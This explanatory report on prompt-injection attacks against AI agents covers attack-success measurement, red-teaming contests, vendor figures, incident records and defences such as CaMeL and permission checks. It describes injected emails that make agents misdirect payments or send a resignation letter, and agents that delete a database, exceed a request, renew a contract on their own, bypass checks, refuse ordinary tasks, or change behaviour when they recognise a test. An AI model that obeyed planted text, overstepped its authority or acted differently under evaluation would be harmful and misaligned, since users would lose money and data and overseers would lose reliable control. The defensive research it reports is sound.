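The 2024 paper acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple and that its agents handled only text. It also suggested limiting the length or format of the planted text to match what a real attacker could do. Such limits matter for attacks like the two-cent transfer to bunq, because a transfer's description field holds far less text than an email.

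Some tests replace the checking program with a second language model that reads the record and judges what happened. *INFUSE* (2026) used both methods. The model judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, and the rule-based check counted 15.4%. The two methods differed much more on the legitimate work. Without any attack, the judge counted 77.5% of tasks as completed by GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old model, but the executable tests passed only 37.5%. Under attack, the two figures fell to 62.6% and 31.7%. Planted text reduced task completion by either measure, but a buyer comparing two agents could be badly misled if one developer used a judge and the other used tests.

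Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest. For this reason, Zou warns in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests create a false sense of security.

### Contests with prize money

In a contest, participants keep inventing new attacks instead of using a fixed list. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs a public platform for attacking AI models, held one with the UK government's AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants shared $171,800 in prizes. They made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, whose names they did not know, and about 62,000 attempts succeeded.

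The contest covered 44 scenarios, including unauthorised access to data and illicit financial actions. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025), the attacker types directly to a medical assistant to obtain another patient's records. The totals therefore include direct attacks as well as indirect prompt injection.

The 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts give a success rate of 3.4%, or about one in 29, but The Decoder reports an average of 12.7%. The difference probably comes from the method of averaging. If participants made most of their attempts against the hardest models or scenarios, an average that weights each model or scenario equally will be higher than the share of all attempts that succeeded.

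Every model failed at least once in every category. The organisers then collected high-impact attacks into a benchmark and ran it on 19 models. Nearly all of these models broke the rules in most scenarios within 10 to 100 queries, according to the AI Security Institute.

A later contest concentrated on indirect attacks and made success harder, because the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from noticing. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, in 41 scenarios that involved calling tools, writing code and operating a computer. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan's own account, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*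 (Dziemian, 2026), emphasises that no model resisted every attack.

The contests' rates of 3.4% and 3.2% are a poor measure of agents' progress between them, because the second contest used different models and scenarios and did not count attacks that the user could see. A model's rate also depends on how many skilled people chose to attack it and how patiently they did so.

Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so an attacker can practise on one product and then try another. But the organisers published 95 attacks that had worked against the model Qwen, and none of them worked on any of the closed commercial models.

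The US government took part through CAISI, a centre within NIST. CAISI values contests because participants develop new attacks against current models and defences. The organisers gave CAISI and the UK institute the full results, but gave each developer only the attacks on its own models.

Gray Swan has since repeated the contest, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. A three-week contest with large prizes now targets "production agent harnesses", the software that surrounds a model in a finished product. Testing these should better reflect what customers use, because a product can contain protections that the model alone lacks. Reflection, one of the contest's sponsors, calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date.

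### What the developers report

Developers also test their own models before release and publish the results in system cards. The table gives some 2026 figures. VentureBeat took the Opus figures from Anthropic's cards, and Digital Applied (2026) did the same for Fable 5. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Agent's job | Attack success rate | Conditions |
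|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Writing code | 0% | 200 attempts, no safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen | 17.8% | One attempt, no safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Operating a screen | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | At least one success by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browsing the web | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards | Per attempt |
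| Claude Fable 5, June | Writing code | 0.41% | Adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Various | 3.77% | OpenAI's own indirect attacks |

Models have improved since the spring. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, calls it the company's most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

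In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, also from September, as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get round a model's rules, so this claim does not establish how Astra responds to instructions in a stranger's email. The table has no results for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and a company using one of those models cannot rely on its predecessor's score.

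### Which figures cannot be compared

Attacks on Claude while it was writing code succeeded 0% of the time against Opus 4.6 in February, and Digital Applied gives a rate of 2.09% for Opus 4.8. A stronger attacker or a different set of tasks could explain the increase, so it does not necessarily mean that Claude became worse at resisting attacks. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is more reliable because both figures come from the same card. The rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41% for Fable 5, about a fivefold improvement.

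An attack's reported success rate depends as much on the unit counted as on the attacker. Some rates are the share of attempts that succeed, while others are the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes ten attempts in each of 100 scenarios. If exactly one attempt succeeds in each of 20 scenarios and none succeed in the other 80, the success rate is 2% per attempt and 20% per scenario.

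Safeguards make an even larger difference. Opus 4.8's rate in the browser test fell from 31.5% to 0.5% when Anthropic turned on its safeguards, and to zero across all 129 environments when it also turned off the model's extended reasoning. The 31.5% rate is a better measure of the model itself, and the 0.5% rate of the product. The model and product are harder to separate for Fable 5.1, because Anthropic's tests included a fallback in which a filter can pass a request to the older Opus 4.8. The result therefore measures the combined system, and some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8.

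OpenAI's tests use different attackers and sometimes a different scale. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks, a rate about 75 times as high. In a direct attack, the user types the attack into the conversation. Indirect attacks matter more to the clerk's company, because its suppliers' emails reach the agent through a tool. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested known attacks on connectors and published a robustness score, where higher is better. Subtracting that score from 100% would put it on the same scale as an attack success rate, but it still wouldn't measure how the model handles new attacks.

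Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a harder task for the attacker, in which the planted text has to extract sensitive information from varied conversations that the attacker has not seen. A model could score well on this test and still obey a simpler planted instruction that needs no knowledge of the conversation, such as one to delete a file.

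First attempts to attack Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when it was operating a screen, but the same model ran the assistant that withstood every attack in the email challenge Willison described. The email result is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would resist attacks when it reads whatever appears on a computer screen.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2's general behaviour, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic says little about how much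 this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audits did not measure prompt injection, so the 43% figure can't be applied to prompt-injection tests. But a simulated office may also look like a test to a model, and if the model is more careful there than in a real office, the published attack success rates are too low.

### Why a low rate can still matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all $k$ of them fail is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

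$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attack has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. That chance is 39% if the success rate is 0.5%, which was the rate against Claude Opus 4.5 and the lowest for any model in the contest.

Real attempts are not independent. In Anthropic's test of Opus 4.6, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% within eight attempts and near certainty long before the 200th. In the test, it took 200 attempts to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios were probably easy to attack, and others almost impossible however many times the attack was repeated.

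A simple example shows the effect. Suppose an attacker's text never deceives half of all companies' agents and deceives the other half 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%. But for a company chosen at random, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-0.98^{100}\right)\approx 43\%,$$

which is well below 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure can push the chance up again, since the hundredth attempt may be much better than the first.

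Outside a laboratory, failed attempts can also expose the attacker. A company that finds one strange email can block the sender and look for others, whereas a contestant can try again without penalty. This defence works less well against an attacker who spreads attempts across many companies. If someone sends one email to each of 10,000 companies and 0.5% of their agents follow its instructions, about 50 attacks succeed, although no company has seen more than one email.

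That calculation assumes that every company has an agent that reads the message and has enough access to follow its instructions, but many companies will not have one. TechRepublic makes the same point about OpenAI's percentages, which measure the share of attempts that succeed in test environments, not the probability of a breach.

A test in which no attack succeeds can show that a weakness is rare under those conditions, but not that it is gone. If attacks on an agent had a true success rate of 1.5%, 200 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in 20.

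### Will it ever be solved?

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), published on 22 December, describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams that target people. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type in the user's accounts. The admission goes against OpenAI's commercial interest, which makes it more credible. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that outside experts regarded the risks as "a feature not a bug".

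OpenAI published the statement with a security update that shows why it expects the contest between attackers and defenders to continue. The company had trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent. This attacker could test an attack in a simulation and revise it based on the agent's simulated response before using it. It could also see the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot. It found strategies that had not appeared in human testing at OpenAI or in outside reports.

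In one demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to all Atlas users. It expects this cycle to make attacks harder and more expensive, but says the nature of prompt injection makes firm guarantees difficult.

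The results from 2026 fit that forecast. Models have become much harder to deceive, even without added safeguards. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. But every model in the contest that He and Zharmagambetov describe failed at least once. In August, OpenAI's indirect attacks still succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against the three versions of GPT-5.6.

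Tests cannot justify the word "ever", because it covers models that nobody has built. David C's argument that language models have no separation between instructions and data supports it better. The tests do show that a year of rapid progress lowered the attack success rates without removing the weakness. To limit what a successful attack can exploit, OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of websites it does not need and to give it specific tasks.

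## How complete is the record of real incidents?

Nobody knows how many attacks on agents in ordinary use take place or how many work, whereas a researcher running a laboratory test knows both. The public record consists mainly of collected press reports, company surveys and a few statements from authorities. These sources give very different impressions of how common agent incidents are, partly because they count different things.

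### Counting press reports

Much of the data on real incidents comes from two public collections: the AI Incident Database, which gathers reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD's monitor. Both cover all kinds of AI. Ezell and colleagues note that these collections rely largely on public information and voluntary reports, so they miss events that companies keep to themselves.

The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which AI contributed to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm, so a total that combines the two will overstate the harm. Some entries do not describe an event. OECD's *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026) summarises press coverage of a report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. According to the monitor's AI-generated explanation, this is a hazard, and the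 article reports no specific AI incident.

The largest count of agent incidents draws on both collections, as well as AI safety research, the security press and online discussions of software failures. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, gathered 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 for the data security company Cyera. They had Claude Opus 4.7 clean the data, pick out the relevant cases and group them, and then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an agent did harm with no outside attacker.

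Halamish and Tokarev call the 344 cases "verified", but they do not describe contacting the companies involved. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Some cases may belong to two categories, but Halamish and Tokarev do not say so. They also give the number of data exposures as 22 in one place and 18 in another.

The study's examples vary in quality. In one, a GitHub user complained that Claude Code, asked only to close one cryptocurrency position, moved about $1,446 in digital currency between the user's own wallets. If true, that was overreach, but it is one person's account, and the money stayed with its owner. The study also includes the Sears case, in which no agent did anything to expose the recordings, and stalled robotaxis, which are very different from an assistant with access to a mailbox. It reports that PocketOS permanently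 lost some recent data, although Railway recovered the database.

Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. Halamish and Tokarev plausibly link the rise to the spread of coding agents. But more users also means more people who can post complaints, and a count of incidents cannot show whether each agent has become more dangerous unless the number of agents in use is also known.

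### One event, several entries

Anyone who combines press reports has to check whether any describe the same event. Cyera's study lists as separate incidents three cases in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a $47,000 bill. One involved a research pipeline, another a system of several agents, and the third a program that made 2.3 million requests over a weekend. These could be three events or one story that changed as people retold it, and the study gives too little detail to determine which.

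The opposite problem arises when one attack has many victims. The theft of Drift's tokens could count as one incident or as several hundred, one for each affected customer. Either method is reasonable, but a total that mixes them means very little.

OWASP, a community of security specialists that publishes widely used lists of software risks, is more selective. It describes its round-up for early 2026 as "not designed to be an exhaustive report", and its next round-up has six selected cases. Both cover 1 to 11 April, so anyone counting incidents across the two would have to check for repeats. They would also have to exclude the technical disclosures that OWASP includes alongside incidents.

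OWASP also covers more than the misuse of access that a victim has given to an agent. According to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, one of the main cases in OWASP's early-2026 report is a breach of Mexican government agencies. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT to help find weaknesses and write code to exploit them. This was an AI-assisted attack, but it is not evidence that a government's own agent failed.

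Some lists record demonstrations as incidents. PointGuard AI's *ElizaOS AI Agent Tricked Into Sending 55 ETH* describes how false memories led an agent to transfer cryptocurrency. The entry calls this a "practical demonstration" but also refers to "attackers" and a "reported exploit". The story appears to come from researchers' experiments with the same software, which a Princeton University blog post describes.

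Security companies compile many of these lists because they have the staff and the data, but they also profit from concern about incidents. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of the company's product Agent Guardian. This doesn't make its cases false, but it gives Cyera an incentive to include more of them, which is a reason to check borderline ones.

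### One in eight AI breaches

The claim that one in eight AI breaches involves an agent comes from a survey of 250 IT and security leaders by HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells protection for AI systems. The figure is a share of the AI breaches that respondents reported, not of all data breaches.

In its announcement, HiddenLayer first says that agents "account for" these breaches and later that the breaches are "linked to" agents. The second wording is weaker, because a breach can involve an agent that did not cause it, as in the Drift thefts.

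The one-in-eight figure is probably based on a small number of cases. Since 31% of the 250 organisations did not know whether they had had an AI breach in the past year, at most about 172 could have known of one. If each of those had reported exactly one breach, one in eight would be about 21 cases. The real number could be lower, because some organisations presumably had no breach, or higher if some had several. The figure is a fair lead for further research, but it cannot support a precise estimate of how many breaches involve agents.

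### Did 88% of organisations have an incident?

Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, surveyed 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents and found that 88% of firms had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year. Because this includes suspected incidents, it does not show that 88% of firms had one. An executive who only worried that an agent had seen the wrong file could truthfully have answered yes.

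Gravitee also estimates that more than 1.5 million agents are "ungoverned" and at risk of "going rogue". It bases this on a total of 3 million agents, and says companies do not actively monitor or secure 47% of them. But 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million, and an unmonitored agent has not necessarily done anything wrong.

Other surveys produce much lower figures. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), 19.5% of 164 respondents, or about 32 organisations, reported an agent-related incident. The share was 47% in a Cloud Security Alliance survey published in April 2026 and commissioned by the agent security company Zenity, and 65% in another Cloud Security Alliance survey published that month.

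| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Commercial connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust, August–September 2025 | A security incident related to agents | 19.5% | NeuralTrust sells AI security |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 | A security incident involving an agent in the past year | 47% | Zenity commissioned the survey |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% | The announcement quotes the head of Token Security, a vendor |
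| Gravitee, 2026 | An experienced or suspected agent-related incident in the past year | 88% | Gravitee sells agent management |

Some of the increase between 2025 and 2026 may be real, since companies were adopting agents quickly. But a real increase cannot explain an 18-point difference between two surveys the same organisation published in the same month. Differences in who was surveyed and what counted as an "incident" probably explain more of the variation.

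The incident rate in NeuralTrust's report depends heavily on which organisations are counted. The report says in one place that 72% of enterprises have implemented or are scaling agents, but in its detailed results 46% have not started. If the detailed figure is right, and only organisations that had started could have had an incident, the 19.5% becomes about 36% of those with agents. The summary also says that 40% "estimate financial losses of $1–10 million". According to the detailed results, these respondents were estimating what a major incident would cost, not reporting money already lost.

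All four surveys are evidence that many security managers think they have a problem. They cannot replace a count of incidents, because nobody outside the companies can examine the events behind the answers.

### The $5 million purchase orders

In a widely repeated story, an attacker manipulated a company's procurement agent into approving $5 million in false purchase orders. The story has no traceable primary source, and no company, court or authority appears to have confirmed it.

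The closest match to the $5 million story is an openly fictional scenario in *The hidden risk of AI autonomy* (Reavis, 2026), in which a message confirms a massive payment to an unknown vendor, approved by the company's own procurement agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also used a procurement agent in one of their hypothetical scenarios. Nothing shows that either text gave rise to the story, but they show that people often use this kind of fraud as an example. The fraud is technically plausible, but that isn't evidence that it happened, and the story should not be counted as an incident until someone identifies the victim.

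### The breach reported in Spain

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, has a better-documented case. On 14 September 2026, it announced its first notification of a personal data breach reportedly carried out with an AI agent. AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* outlines the attack. The agent looked for weaknesses in generic files and logged in. It then searched the application for flaws on its own and found one that let it change personal data and open invoices.

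The AEPD attributes the attack to an agent because the affected organisation did so in its notification. Francisco Pérez Bes, the authority's deputy director, warns that this information still needs analysis. The Spanish text puts the central claim in the conditional ("habría sido ejecutado"), which Spanish writers use for unconfirmed reports.

In its description, the AEPD refers to "a well-known language model" without naming it, and does not explain how the agent obtained a working login. If the attacker supplied a stolen password, the attack began in an ordinary way. The AEPD also does not explain what convinced the organisation that it was dealing with an agent. A conventional script can also try many addresses quickly, so speed alone would be weak evidence. Requests that changed sensibly in response to each error would be better evidence, and the model provider's record of the attacker's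 prompts would be better still.

Markovic (2026), in *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*, writes that the breach was blamed on an agent "acting on its own". The AEPD, however, says that a third party appears to have used the agent to link the stages of an attack. The agent may have chosen its own steps, but a person seems to have chosen the target. The attacker, not the victim, had deployed the agent.

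The label "first" may also be wrong, because earlier cases may be among the 4,494 breach notifications that AEPD (2026) counted in the twelve months to June 2026. An organisation that did not recognise an agent's activity in its logs would have had no reason to mention an agent. Monthly notifications rose from 287 in February to 786 in March, but it would be a mistake to attribute the rise to AI, because the totals do not show its cause. Pérez Bes says that a single notification does not establish a statistical trend.

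### Are agent incidents rare or hidden?

Sceptics think few incidents are on record because criminals have easier methods. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry for *Beyond Predictable Paths*. They found a large academic literature on attacking AI but "relatively few documented operational incidents". They write that earlier studies showed attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and supply-chain compromise to sophisticated attacks on a model.

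A survey by the security company Thales found a similar pattern. Among organisations that had suffered attacks on their cloud systems, 67% cited credential theft as a technique used against the infrastructure that manages those systems, according to Fortune (2026). Sophos (2026), another security company, concludes that AI is mainly helping attackers carry out familiar attacks faster, and that evidence of entirely new types of attack is "limited rather than absent".

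This evidence is good but only partly fits the question. The studies that Pustozerova and colleagues cite date from 2023 and 2024, before most companies had agents worth attacking. They also concern attacks carefully optimised against a particular model, whereas planting a sentence in an email can take as little effort as phishing. Credential theft and agent incidents also overlap when the stolen credential is an agent's token, so a survey could correctly record the Drift thefts under both headings.

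The opposing view is that many agent incidents go undetected or unreported. Stellar Cyber's *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026* argues that ordinary monitoring tools look for unusual human behaviour, so an agent doing what an attacker wants can look normal. Stellar Cyber sells security software, but confirmed cases support its argument. Services Australia did not notice the Medicare break-in, and none of the Indian organisations in CERT-In's disclosure detected the agents in their systems.

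Companies may also keep quiet about the incidents they find. In HiddenLayer's survey, 53% of respondents admitted they had withheld a breach report because they feared a backlash, although 85% supported mandatory disclosure. Halamish and Tokarev think incidents involving leaked secrets and excessive permissions are especially likely to go unreported, because a company can often replace a key or reverse a change before anyone outside notices. METR gives a similar warning about its own catalogue of agents that knowingly ignored their users.

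Under-reporting alone does not refute the sceptics, because companies also hide phishing attacks and stolen passwords. Agents would account for a larger share of incidents than the record suggests if their incidents were harder to detect or more likely to be kept secret. The Australian and Indian cases are some evidence that they are harder to detect, but the agents in those cases came from outside, so the cases are weaker evidence about a company's own assistant. There is no comparable evidence about secrecy.

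The two views are compatible. Phishing and stolen passwords are probably still far more common than attacks that deceive a company's agent, and the public count of agent incidents is probably too low. Nobody can say by how much, and multiplying the count by a guessed factor would only hide this uncertainty.

### Which records would settle a case?

Suppose the clerk's company discovers that €4,000 has gone to a stranger's account. The bank has a valid request for the payment, but the request could have come from a thief, a compromised component, or an agent that was deceived or made a mistake.

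Ezell and colleagues propose keeping three kinds of information for investigators. Activity logs record what the agent read, produced and did, including the user's prompts and any written reasoning. System documentation covers the model, its standing instructions and the surrounding software, and investigators may sometimes need access to the system itself. Information about tools covers what each tool could do and whether it had a fault.

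With these records, an investigator could compare what the agent read with what it requested and what the bank received. If the supplier's email contained hidden text with the stranger's account number, and the agent put that number in its payment request, the agent was probably deceived. If the agent requested the right account but the bank received the wrong one, something changed the number on the way, and the investigator should examine the payment tool and its version. If the agent's log has no payment request, but the bank saw the agent's token in use from an unfamiliar computer, the token was most likely stolen. That conclusion depends on the log being complete, since an intruder might have deleted the entry.

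An agent's own mistake is harder to establish. The investigator would have to rule out anything the agent read that pointed to the wrong account, then work out where the error began. Ezell and colleagues distinguish flaws in the system, such as poor training or instructions, from problems in its surroundings, such as an unclear request or a broken tool. Either can lead to what they call a cognitive error, where the agent misreads information or makes a bad decision. They treat these as links in a chain, so an investigator who finds planted text still has to work out why it reached the model, perhaps because a filter was missing.

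The agent's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning revealed its plan to cheat, but also evidence that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can teach it to hide the behaviour. Tool requests and their results are stronger evidence because they record what happened.

Often no single company has all the records of an incident. In an example from Fortune (2026), a customer asks an agent to find a shirt but not buy it, and the agent orders it anyway. The retailer has the order, the agent's provider has the instruction and the payment service has the charge. Even if all three records are accurate, there may be nothing linking the charge to the task. Attaching a shared task identifier to each tool request would help investigators connect the records. They would still have to allow for clocks that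 show different times, a problem Pustozerova and colleagues raise for systems spread across several computers.

Pustozerova and colleagues also propose recording each time an agent reads or writes its memory or passes work to another agent. Without these records, an investigator might never connect a wrong payment in June with the false note that the clerk's agent saved in March. The EU's AI Act requires some systems to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. If the agent had not used the March note until November, a company that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted the record of the agent saving it.

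Keeping more logs also creates a security risk. A log detailed enough to explain the payment would contain the supplier's email, the clerk's request and the company's bank details, and a thief who could not get into the mailbox might find copies of its contents there. Investigators need these details, but a public database should not publish them. This is one reason the public record will remain incomplete even when a company knows exactly what happened.

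## Which safeguards limit the damage?

Logs help a company explain a wrong payment only after the money has gone. Other safeguards act earlier, inside the model, around its tools or at the bank. Where a safeguard acts determines which causes of harm it can affect. For example, training a model to distrust hidden text does not stop an attacker from using a stolen access token.

### Training and filters

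Developers train models to ignore instructions in the text they retrieve. The customer has nothing to configure, and recent models resist far more attacks than older ones, but the training may not carry over to new kinds of attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports tests of several defences on cases from an existing benchmark, where no attack succeeded even without a defence, and then on newly generated cases. On the new cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time both against SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, and with no defence. SecAlign is a separate model that might have done worse without its training, so the equal rates don't prove the training useless. The results do show that a perfect score on existing cases doesn't reliably predict performance on new ones.

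A cautious model may also refuse harmless work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary tasks with no attack in them. They suspect the model associated the benchmark with attacks, in which case real users would see fewer refusals.

A filter checks text before it reaches the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared filters on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, an older model. A detector that flags suspicious text cut the attack success rate from 58% to 8%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83% to 41%. A sanitiser, a second language model that removes suspicious instructions and passes on the rest, stopped every attack, and the agent still completed 74% of ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks are weak.

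Filters that block the same share of attacks can differ widely in how much they interfere with the agent's work. In the newly generated cases, two filters each let 7.5% of attacks through, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with one and 90% with the other. Filters also tend to miss text that looks like ordinary data, as bunq's filter did with the two-cent transfer.

### CaMeL, step by step

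In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, one model plans the work before any untrusted text arrives. That model never receives the text, so the design does not depend on recognising attacks. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how it builds on his earlier proposal for using two models.

Suppose the clerk asks the agent to check a supplier's latest invoice and pay it if it matches the company's records. A "privileged" model receives this request and the list of tools, but not the email containing the invoice. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the invoice details, looks up the supplier's record, compares the two and pays if they agree.

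An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When the program needs a detail from the email, the interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model, which can only return the requested value, such as an amount. A hidden instruction in the email may make this model return a wrong value, but cannot make it send a payment because it has no tools.

The quarantined model could still return a stranger's account number, a weakness in Willison's original proposal. CaMeL's interpreter therefore tags each value with its source, and the tag carries over to anything derived from that value. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's rules. If account numbers must come from the company's records, a number from the email fails the check, and the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the clerk.

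Hidden text cannot add a step to the program, but it can influence which of the planned steps run. If it leads the quarantined model to return a false amount that matches the record, the program pays. The money would go to the real supplier, so a stranger would gain nothing, but the company might pay an invoice it should have disputed.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL stops nearly every attack in AgentDojo. Bhagwatkar and colleagues cite its published result with GPT-4o, in which no attacks succeeded and CaMeL completed 53.6% of ordinary tasks. In their own run without a defence, the agent completed 83%. In a later run in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded either, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

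The largest test, in *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), used 15 openly available models, most of them small. With CaMeL, 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, compared with 2,322 without it, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 24.9%. Small models often wrote programs that would not run, even after up to ten rounds of repair. The repairs added to the number of tokens processed, which was about 94,000 per task with CaMeL and 28,000 without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as "maintaining comparable task performance", which is hard to reconcile with the drop in completed tasks.

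CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. However, they ran CaMeL without its rules on data, including the kind that would check the supplier's account number. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on those checks halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes. A company that uses them should not expect drops as small as those Peters-Gill and colleagues measured.

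Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking that let a program reveal a secret without the tags showing it. They built an alternative with machine-checked security proofs. In AgentDojo's banking tests, it resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs.

CaMeL's protection can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked three agents, all running CaMeL, to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A planted instruction in the applicant database passed safely through the first two agents as data. The second agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded in their tests.

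### The Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two is simpler to apply. It bars an unsupervised agent from combining all three of untrusted input, sensitive access and the power to change or send things. Meta gives examples of which one a developer might restrict. A travel assistant reads the web and has the customer's details, so it needs confirmation for each booking. A research assistant can browse freely because its browser holds no saved logins. A coding agent can change live systems if it reads only material from trusted authors.

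An agent can also switch properties during a session, as long as the switch goes one way. For example, it might read the web first and then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal records. Any instruction planted in a web page would still be in the conversation, but the agent could not send the records out.

Developers can apply the rule without special software, but Meta offers no test results for it. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive permissions. An agent like the one at PocketOS, which deleted a live database during an internal job, could comply with the rule because it need not read anything from outside. Meta adds that the rule does not suit some useful agents well, such as those that run in the background with nobody to approve their actions.

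### Permissions checked outside the model

A check outside the model can refuse an action regardless of what the model has read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates why the check should cover the task as well as the tool. In its example, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The seller and amount may be permitted, but the agent has no authority to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task, with a new approval for anything beyond it.

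Short-lived credentials also limit the damage from theft, because a stolen token that expires within an hour soon stops working. After a theft, a company has to stop the agent and revoke its tokens separately, because a token already issued to another service may keep working after the agent stops.

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, put the permission check on a separate machine that the agent could not alter. In AgentDojo's banking tests, the check blocked all seven harmful tool calls the agents attempted, along with one legitimate payment to a new recipient. Seven calls are too few to estimate a failure rate. Kodathala also found that agents with built-in tools sometimes used them to bypass the check, so a company has to turn off every route around it. A deceived agent can still do any harm that its user's permissions allow.

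An agent's own model should not write the agent's permissions. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a system in which the model drafts a policy for each request and ordinary software enforces it, with 15 models. The policies drafted by 14 of them let through a total of 676 attacks. The policies also blocked legitimate work, and task completion fell from 59.4% to 43.8%.

Their own design, CapLite, uses fixed rules instead. The agent may make a payment only if the user specifies the recipient and amount in the request or confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. The clerk's request to "pay the invoice" doesn't specify an account, so CapLite would require the clerk's confirmation before the agent could pay.

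### Approving without reading

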